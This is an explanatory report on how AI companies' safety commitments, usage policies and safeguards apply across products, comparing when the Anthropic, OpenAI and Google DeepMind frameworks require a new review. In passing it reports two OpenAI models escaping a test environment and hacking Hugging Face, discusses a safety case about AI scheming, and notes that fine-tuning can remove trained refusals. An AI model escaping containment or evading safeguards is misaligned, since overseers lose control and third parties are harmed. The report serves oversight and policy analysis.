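# How AI safety commitments, usage policies and safeguards carry over to new products

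## What safety promises are attached to

AI companies publish promises about how they will build, test and release their systems, set rules for how customers may use them, and build in protections against misuse and malfunction. Many of these measures date from when the main product was a text chatbot. The same companies now sell voice assistants, image tools, software that edits files and fills in forms, and access to their models for other firms to build on. A protection that works in the chatbot may be missing from a newer product, depending largely on what the protection is attached to.

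A commitment is a company's public promise about how it will develop, test or release AI, whether voluntary or required by law. The most detailed commitments are in safety frameworks, documents in which a company lists the severe risks it tests for and the protections it will apply at each level of capability. A usage policy sets out what customers and users may do with the models. A safeguard is a technical or procedural protection, such as a filter or a human check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the two usual technical safeguards: the company trains its models to respond safely, and it uses classifiers, separate programs that sort safe content from unsafe, to check inputs and outputs. A policy and a safeguard can cover different products, as when a company forbids a use on all its products but runs a filter against it on only one.

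People reach a model through many surfaces, including phone apps, websites, browsers and other companies' products. Much of the traffic passes through an API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Some surfaces are agents. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done, whereas a chatbot stops after replying. For example, given photographs of travel receipts, an agent can read them, sort the expenses and file the claim. The difference matters for safety because, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes, a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly.

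### From the weights to the contract

The innermost place to put a protection is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that "model" should mean only these trained parameters and their architecture, and "system" the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory paragraph in *AI Act Documents*, models are likewise components of AI systems and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems.

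Refusals that a company trains into a model's weights carry over to any product that uses those weights, but filters around the model do not. OpenAI explained this in August 2025, when it released two models that anyone can download. A developer's published report on the safety testing of a model or product is usually called a system card, but OpenAI titled this one *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) because other people would build the systems. OpenAI warned that some of those systems would need extra safeguards to replicate the protections around its own API and products. The trained refusals are also less secure in downloadable models, because a determined attacker can remove them by fine-tuning the model (training it further), and OpenAI cannot then revoke access.

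The weights are only one part of an AI system. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software through which a model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of its work. Under either definition, attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, as Anthropic says of its own products.

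A product is a system with an audience and default settings, and two products built on the same model can differ a lot. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents. ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, continues without approval once the user has started it. In tools that businesses use to build their own agents, guardrails are often optional modules that the customer has to configure.

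Safety promises can also be attached to the channel through which a model is sold. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people using its apps, developers using its API, customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of other companies' products that integrate Claude. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have a separate rule for one channel. A platform that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs prior approval, while an app that only uses a model to power a feature does not.

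The contract is the outermost layer. OpenAI's services agreement requires business customers not to let end users break its policies. Terms can also vary by product. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* prohibit customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images. A contract gives the company grounds to cut off someone's access, but does not by itself change what the model will produce.

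A remedy at one layer, such as the app, can miss a problem at another, such as the underlying model. Sun and colleagues recount that Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

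The table shows how five common safeguards tend to fare on four surfaces. It draws on OpenAI's account of its downloadable models, the agent index, and the layer-by-layer comparison of chat apps and APIs in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). The table is simplified, and individual products differ from it.

| Safeguard | Company's own app | API | Another company's product | Downloaded weights |
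|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present | Present | Present until someone retrains the model |
| Standing instructions to the model | Company writes them | Developer writes them, or nobody does | Product's maker writes them | Whoever runs the model writes them |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Company runs them | Company runs them | Company filters the API traffic; product's maker may add more | Whoever runs the model must build them |
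| Account monitoring | Company sees the user's account | Company sees the developer's account | Company sees the maker's account, often not the person typing | Company sees nothing |
| Human approval before an action | Company can build it in | Developer must build it | Varies by product | Whoever runs the model must build it |

### How carry-over fails

Sometimes a promise's wording does not cover a new product. Every commitment, policy or law has a scope clause, which defines the models, products, people or uses it covers, and this clause is often vaguer than it looks. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for the claim that its AI was not capable of scheming against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in that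 argument meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. If it meant the language model alone, the argument would not cover a product that gave the model a memory.

Companies do revise their wording to cover new products. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* added a section on attacks against computers and networks, and guidance on how the existing rules apply to agents. OpenAI went further in October 2025 and adopted a single set of policies for all its products and services. Broad wording like this takes little effort and closes the gap in the written rules, but it does not cause anyone to test anything.

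The wording of a commitment can cover a new product even though nothing triggers a review of it. A trigger is an event, such as a new release or a jump in capability, that obliges the company to do a review. If only a new model counts, a company can give an old model new tools without triggering one. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products in their index: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the other chat-based agents relied on documents about the underlying model. The index records only what companies had made public by the end of 2025, so some may have reviewed their agents without publishing the results. New models can also go without a system card, as GPT-4.1 did when OpenAI released it in 2025.

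Behaviour can also change on one surface without an announcement that would prompt a new review. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked how strongly various models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. On the social network X, the default version of xAI's Grok went from strong endorsement to almost none within three months, while Grok's score through the API stayed at 75. The change on X was arguably an improvement, but anyone monitoring Grok only through the API would have missed it, as they would have missed a change for the worse.

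In the remaining kind of failure, a company does review the product, but the safeguard is still missing or does not work. For example, limits on Grok's image editing applied on some routes to the tool but not on others. A safeguard can also be present but weak. The child safety group Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

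The most direct measurement of a protection weakening between surfaces comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*. They wrote a message of about 120 words in which a distressed person describes an injury after a fight. They gave it to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok as text in the app, as speech in the app, and as speech through the API, and collected 30 replies for each combination. Every reply to text in the app and to speech through the API told the user to get medical care. With speech in the app, only 25 of 30 replies did so for Claude and for Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. Shorter replies do not explain GPT's drop, since its spoken and written replies were about equally long, at medians of 113 and 118 words.

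One weakness of the API was that none of its 120 replies included a question about whether the user was safe. That question appeared in 23 of 30 replies from Claude's text app and 22 of 30 from its voice app.

The experiment used a single scenario, and for three of the four companies the API served a different model from the app, so some of the contrast may come from the models. Claude's API did not accept audio, so Claude received a transcript with measurements of the voice instead. The drop between typing and speaking in the apps is harder to attribute to such differences, except for GPT, whose app replies came through a task-oriented version of ChatGPT. The experiment is more useful as a warning against testing one surface and assuming the others behave the same way than as an estimate of how much protection falls.

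### Why the checks multiply

A hypothetical company has the five safeguards in the table, four surfaces, and three kinds of input (text, images and speech). It has to test 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations to know that every safeguard works everywhere. If it then launches a browser agent and adds video input, the total rises to 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, so these two product decisions add 40 checks.

The real number would usually be lower, because not every surface accepts every input and one test may cover two surfaces that share the same filter. The obvious shortcut is to test thoroughly through the API, which is easy to automate, and assume the results also apply to the apps.

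Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven chat systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to the closest matching APIs. They ran each question from nine benchmarks five times. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but some differences were much larger. One test of sycophancy checks whether a model takes the user's side in both of two opposite versions of a dispute, and a higher score means less sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% on it through the API and 44.2% in the app. GPT 5.3 Instant, however, did slightly better in the app on a test of social bias.

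The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the apps by adding approximate versions of the apps' hidden instructions. The average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the apps and API ran exactly the same version of each model, so the cause is still unclear. The cause hardly matters to an outside tester, because either way the API results did not describe the product people use. However, the benchmarks mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, so the study is only indirect evidence about refusals and filters.

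### Gaps and deliberate differences

There is a good case for varying protections between products, because products carry different risks. Anthropic's policy requires anyone who connects its models to machinery that could injure people to keep a qualified person able to stop the equipment, and to have something independent of the model enforce the operating limits, which would be pointless for a chatbot. The same policy allows looser protection for some users. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, because filters that stop attackers also hinder legitimate work. OpenAI likewise writes that capable models need safeguards "proportionate to the risks they pose", and it grants exceptions that hold only for an approved partner, use and set of conditions.

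*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) gives a deeper reason to doubt uniform safeguards. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, it argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and their foreseeable misuse, whereas company safety frameworks mostly enforce a boundary around the model. The paper grants that enforcing this boundary can reduce risk, but copying it onto every product would not show that each product is acceptably safe.

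A difference between two products is not necessarily a fault. A coverage gap is a product or use that a protection was meant to cover but doesn't, either because of its wording or in practice. A difference is deliberate when the company knew about it before release, chose it for a reason connected to the product's risks, and can say what provides the protection instead. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, comes fairly close to meeting this standard. It requires approval for actions by default, though customers can switch this off, and it works mainly on a company's internal databases, which limits the damage outside. Perplexity's Comet acts with far more freedom on the open web, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the agent itself. Perplexity may have done one privately, but outsiders can't tell whether its choices were deliberate.

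The voice results are harder to classify. Lee and colleagues caution that more protective statements are not always better, and a company could reasonably want spoken replies to be brief. But under British clinical guidance, anyone with concerns after a head injury should seek medical advice at once, however mild the injury seems. A company that chose to give that advice less often by voice would need a reason, and a wish for brevity does not explain GPT's results.

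## What company safety frameworks cover and when they require a new review

Safety frameworks deal with new products more directly than most commitments do, because they set out when a company must test again. They grew out of two sets of voluntary pledges whose wording gave companies a lot of discretion.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities and to publish reports on what the models could do. The commitments that referred to particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which at the time included GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. A new product built on GPT-4 therefore fell outside those particular commitments, regardless of what the product could do.

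The wording also left unclear which later models the pledge covered. If "frontier" meant the level of the leading models in July 2023, the pledge would cover nearly every major release since. If the frontier moved as the industry advanced, a company just behind the leader might never have to test anything. A separate commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images excluded the default voices of AI assistants because listeners could easily recognise them as artificial.

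Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments covered "models or systems", and the companies agreed to consider the context in which they deploy a model as well as its capabilities. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model or system if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But the companies set their own thresholds, and although they promised to assess risk throughout a system's life, they did not specify which changes after launch would require a new assessment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published frameworks, and each had to decide that for itself.

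A hypothetical release shows how differently three company safety frameworks set the conditions for a new review. A company tested a chat model before launch, found it below every danger threshold, and has sold it for some months. It now gives the same model a browser and lets it work alone on tasks that take eight hours. The model's weights do not change. Does the company have to review the model again?

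### Anthropic's calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, requires reviews mainly on a schedule. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, how it protects against catastrophic misuse and malfunction, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers every model Anthropic has deployed publicly as of a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

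Anthropic includes an internal model in its reports only if the model could pose risks well beyond those of models in earlier reports, either by automating AI research or by pursuing aims its developers did not intend (misalignment). Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

Anthropic also has to publish an extra analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models already covered.

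Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had more mechanical triggers. From October 2024, Anthropic had to run a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency gains, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. Those improvements might have included better tools for an unchanged model. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic found that testing so often left teams too little time to improve the tests. Version 3.4 of the policy has neither the compute trigger nor the six-month trigger.

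Under the current policy, adding the browser does not by itself require a review. It would if Anthropic itself judged that the model had become "significantly more capable", but the policy describes this as a comparison between models and does not mention tools. Otherwise, Anthropic does not have to consider the browser until the next Risk Report. That could take about seven months if Anthropic launched the browser the day after one report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later and published the next one six months after that.

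In the meantime, another clause requires Anthropic either to keep to a Risk Report's description of a safeguard or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. If a report described filters on all public products and the browser lacked them, Anthropic would have to disclose the difference, though generally in the next report.

The consequences of a review have also changed. Under Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the danger thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. The 2026 policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. A new review of the browser product would therefore be more likely to lead to a published argument about risk than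 to stop a launch.

### OpenAI's test for new features

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the only one of the three that lists new features as a possible reason for a review. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but only harms severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In each area, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development too.

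OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. Examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff use it. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or adding "significant new features", also counts if it means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

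The hypothetical release fits the last example closely, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether the earlier reports apply. Suppose it had tested the model only as a chatbot and found it somewhat below the High level for cybersecurity. With a browser and eight hours to work unsupervised, the model could plausibly reach that level, so OpenAI should test again. If the original tests had already included a browser and long tasks, OpenAI could reasonably reuse the results. Its policy is to test a model in the best available harness and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

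OpenAI makes the decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, settles unclear cases. Senior management appoints the group's members and can act without the group.

Some evidence suggests that long tasks should be tested separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests. The hypothetical chat model lacks that special training, but its old test results would still be a poor guide to how it handles long-running work.

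OpenAI also published a legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise risk. A browser that raised risk would meet the second condition even if the model had not changed.

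Events in the summer of 2026 tested the rules for internal use. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused some internal work on the model. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to go further and halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI did not confirm the rating until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

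In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, two weeks before it confirmed Astra's rating. OpenAI did act on the threshold before release, but it was still working out what the threshold required when it already had a model that might have crossed it.

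### Google DeepMind's later versions

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies reviews to a model and its later versions. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google tests it against thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. It can skip this assessment for a low-risk release, such as access for a few trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the risk.

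Google counts releases to its own employees as deployment, but the safeguards it requires for them depend on the risk. It does not require deployment safeguards against misuse for internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. It does require deployment safeguards against the dangers of misalignment and automated AI research for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure.

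A later version of a model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, had only the first condition, judging by the sentence quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. The second condition saves Google from repeating tests after harmless improvements, but it also lets the company decide that a more capable version needs no full review. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall, but criticised its reliance on internal judgement and its thin section on governance.

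The hypothetical release would probably not require a new review. Google checks for material changes when it finishes a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run, and this release involves none. If Google had retrained the model to use the browser, it would do the check, and then a full assessment if both conditions held.

The product's main protection under this framework is the original assessment, in which Google tries to test a model with the kinds of software people are likely to build around it. If the testers foresaw an eight-hour browsing agent, they would already have considered the product. Otherwise, no clause clearly requires them to reassess the model, although monitoring after release could lead Google to revise its assessment.

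The table compares the three frameworks on what they cover and what triggers a new review.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company reviews | All its public models on a set date | Each new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | A new frontier model and its later versions |
| Internal use | Counts if the risks well exceed those of earlier models | Counts for significant agents that advance the frontier | Counts for high-risk uses, and only for some dangers |
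| Jump in capability | Extra analysis | New review if a threshold is plausibly in reach | New review if the jump could undermine the earlier reasoning |
| Added training compute | No longer a trigger | Not a trigger | Not a trigger |
| Elapsed time | Report every three to six months | No fixed interval for retesting a model | No fixed interval for retesting a model |
| Same model with a browser and long tasks | Waits for the next report | Review if the earlier reports no longer apply | No explicit trigger |

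### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. The two sides disagreed over one line of the framework, but this was a possible legal case because a California law, SB 53, obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both positions.

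The disputed line is in a table that matches each level of capability with its risks and safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The neighbouring column describes two risks: attackers could automate and scale up their work, and a model could get around OpenAI's own containment and monitoring. The description of the second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", by which OpenAI means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

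OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so it concluded that it did not have to apply the extra protections. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

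The plain wording supports the Midas Project's reading. Other safeguards in the table carry their own conditions, such as applying only before external deployment, so OpenAI could have written a condition about autonomy into this one. An outside reader had also understood the line this way well before the dispute. In April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, with no condition about autonomy, though it added the word "probably".

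OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose better. Under the framework, the company must work out how harm could happen and then choose safeguards against it. The only risk in this row that misalignment safeguards clearly address depends on autonomy, so it would be odd to require them for a model that could not act as a rogue agent.

A third reading fits the document better than either. An appendix on misalignment lists several claims that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that the risk is low enough, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. The requirement therefore still applies to a model with weak autonomy, but that weakness is one way to satisfy it. On this reading, OpenAI had to make a documented case that the model could not act autonomously for long, but it did not necessarily have to build anything new.

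An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to want more evidence than proxy evaluations, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out a cyberattack unaided.

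The clause also concerns large-scale internal deployment, so a breach would depend on how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model and what protections they had, which outsiders can't easily see. The public release is a separate matter under this line of the table.

Under OpenAI's interpretation, a new product could make the safeguards mandatory even if the model isn't retrained. How long a model can work unaided depends partly on the tools and software around it, so GPT-5.3-Codex might gain the missing autonomy if OpenAI put it into a product that let it work for days. The safeguards would then be required, but someone would have to notice the new autonomy and test for it.

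California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked, so the exchange did not settle which reading the law would enforce. Penalties for violating SB 53 could run into millions of dollars. The framework rewrite that OpenAI announced in August gave it a chance to fix the line, although OpenAI said it was making the change because models were approaching the Critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

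### Scoring companies on their promises

The Midas Project compared one release with one document. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

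These scores measure what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that kept its excellent security secret would score badly, which may partly explain the result on weights. Still, the public can't rely much on a promise that nobody outside the company can check. The researchers recommended clearer commitments and more attention to the supply chain, in which one company's model is used in another company's product.

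*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. The study assessed only the written frameworks, not whether companies followed them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

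Newer arrangements give outsiders more access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*) in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Evaluators with this access could check facts that outsiders could not check in the Codex dispute, such as how staff use a model internally.

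Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. They do not assess the results. If Anthropic gave an old model a browser and waited until the next scheduled Risk Report to discuss it, the reviewers could correctly find that the company had followed these commitments.

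## Which releases get a published safety report

A company that reviews a new product may publish a full system card, an addendum or nothing, and outsiders depend on what it publishes. An addendum is a shorter report that updates an earlier card and refers back to it for anything unchanged. Some laws now require reports on the most capable models, but companies still largely choose which products to report on and in how much detail.

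The recent reports listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page follow a rough pattern. Releases that give a model a new way to act or communicate tend to get a full system card. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) covers an agent with a browser, a terminal for running code and access to services such as Google Drive. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. New versions of a chat model more often get an addendum or an "update", as GPT-5.2 did in the *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

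| OpenAI release | Date | Report | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | Better programming; API only at first |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Full card | More advanced reasoning |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Full card | Browser, terminal and connected accounts |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Addendum | New versions of two chat models |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Full card | Coding agent for very long tasks |
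| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Update | New versions of GPT-5 models |
| GPT-Live-1 | July 2026 | Full card | Simultaneous listening and speaking |
| Dots | September 2026 | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card | Always-on agents built on an existing model |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | Addendum | New model |

The type of report is a poor guide to the amount of testing. Many full system cards from earlier years were narrower than OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduces GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum covers teenage users, images, mental health, hallucinations and actions taken through tools. It also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

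### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only through its API. It advertised the model as better than some of its existing models, particularly at programming, but published no system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a system card.

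In *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop reports that it asked OpenAI for its policy on which releases get a published safety report, and OpenAI pointed to two documents. The Preparedness Framework calls for a review when a new deployment could plausibly reach a danger threshold. A 2023 post, using the wording of the White House commitments, gives priority to models more powerful than the industry frontier.

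Both documents concern which models OpenAI should test for serious dangers, so they are a weaker reason for not publishing ordinary results, such as how often jailbreaks succeed. OpenAI also did not limit its cards to dangerous models. The same week, it published a full card for o3 and o4-mini, although neither reached the High threshold in any of the framework's categories.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the narrower criticism that OpenAI should have been clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether a company needs to do such testing, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it.

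SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran its own tests of GPT-4.1 in more than 1,000 simulated cases. It built a financial adviser chatbot with standing instructions it had originally written for GPT-4o, including 11 security rules. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not solve the problem. Rewriting them from scratch gave better results but took the team four to five hours.

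SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and the test used a single chatbot with instructions tuned to the older model. The comparison still resembles what a business does when it replaces the model in an existing product. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, so many customers were likely to do that. A system card might not have included this test, but it would have given them safety results to compare.

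In May 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and replaced GPT-4o mini with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for free and paying users. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quotes the company's defence that GPT-4.1 "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model". OpenAI also argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card.

This argument is reasonable for severe risks, since a weaker model with the same inputs is unlikely to create a new one, but it is less convincing for a consumer app. The April release went to developers, who write their own instructions and choose their own audience. The May release went to the general public, including people who talk to ChatGPT when they are in distress. A model's responses to these people can change even if it has no new modality.

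Also in May, OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page showing its models' results on hallucinations, harmful content and jailbreaks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI's explanation that system cards give results at launch, whereas the hub would let it keep sharing them. This partly addresses the problem of models changing after release, but the scores are a poor substitute for a system card's account of which product the company tested and what safeguards surround it.

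### Gemini 2.5 Pro and "experimental" releases

Google's dispute began a few weeks earlier and was about timing. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, with the label "experimental" and without a model card. Within days, free users of the Gemini app could try it. Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

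Google waited to publish the model card because an experimental release lets a company gather feedback and improve a model before finishing it. That would be a good reason if only a small group of testers had access. Once anyone with an account can use the model, calling it experimental does little to reduce the risk, and a model card published three weeks later can't help people decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

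In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. The disagreement was largely about whether an experimental release to the public counts as deployment. Google DeepMind's current framework generally requires testing before the first external release, but that requirement does not determine when the results must be published.

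### What an addendum leaves to the earlier card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is a short report on two updated chat models. OpenAI wrote that the safety measures were largely the same as for GPT-5 and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for details. It kept GPT-5's High rating for biological and chemical risks, along with the safeguards that go with it. For cyberattacks and self-improving AI, OpenAI tested near-final versions and concluded that neither model had a plausible chance of reaching High, but it gave no figures.

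OpenAI did repeat its tests on harmful content, jailbreaks and harmful requests that combine text with images. The harmful-content test uses conversations based on real ones, chosen because existing models had handled them badly, so its scores do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

Since GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had also expanded its standard tests to include conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and conversations in which a user might become unhealthily attached to ChatGPT, which it calls emotional reliance. Both new models did slightly worse on emotional reliance than their immediate predecessors. In early measurements with real users, GPT-5.1 Thinking clearly improved, while GPT-5.1 Instant may have got worse. OpenAI released both models and said it was investigating further.

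These results depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August launch version of GPT-5 Instant on every harmful-content test. But it did slightly worse than the October version, which ChatGPT used in the weeks before the update, on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance.

These findings also weaken OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 Instant was another chat model in the same app and added no new modality, yet testing showed changes that matter to vulnerable users.

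The addendum has no results for speech, prompt injection or tool use. OpenAI may have tested all three, but readers would have to look for results in reports on other models. One week later, OpenAI published a separate card for a coding agent, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*. It covers product-level protections such as sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated part of a computer, and limits on network access.

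### Which product the results describe

A full card can also leave readers unsure which product its results apply to. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offers both models in ChatGPT Work, in the coding agent Codex and through the API. These three differ in their tools and in who writes the standing instructions.

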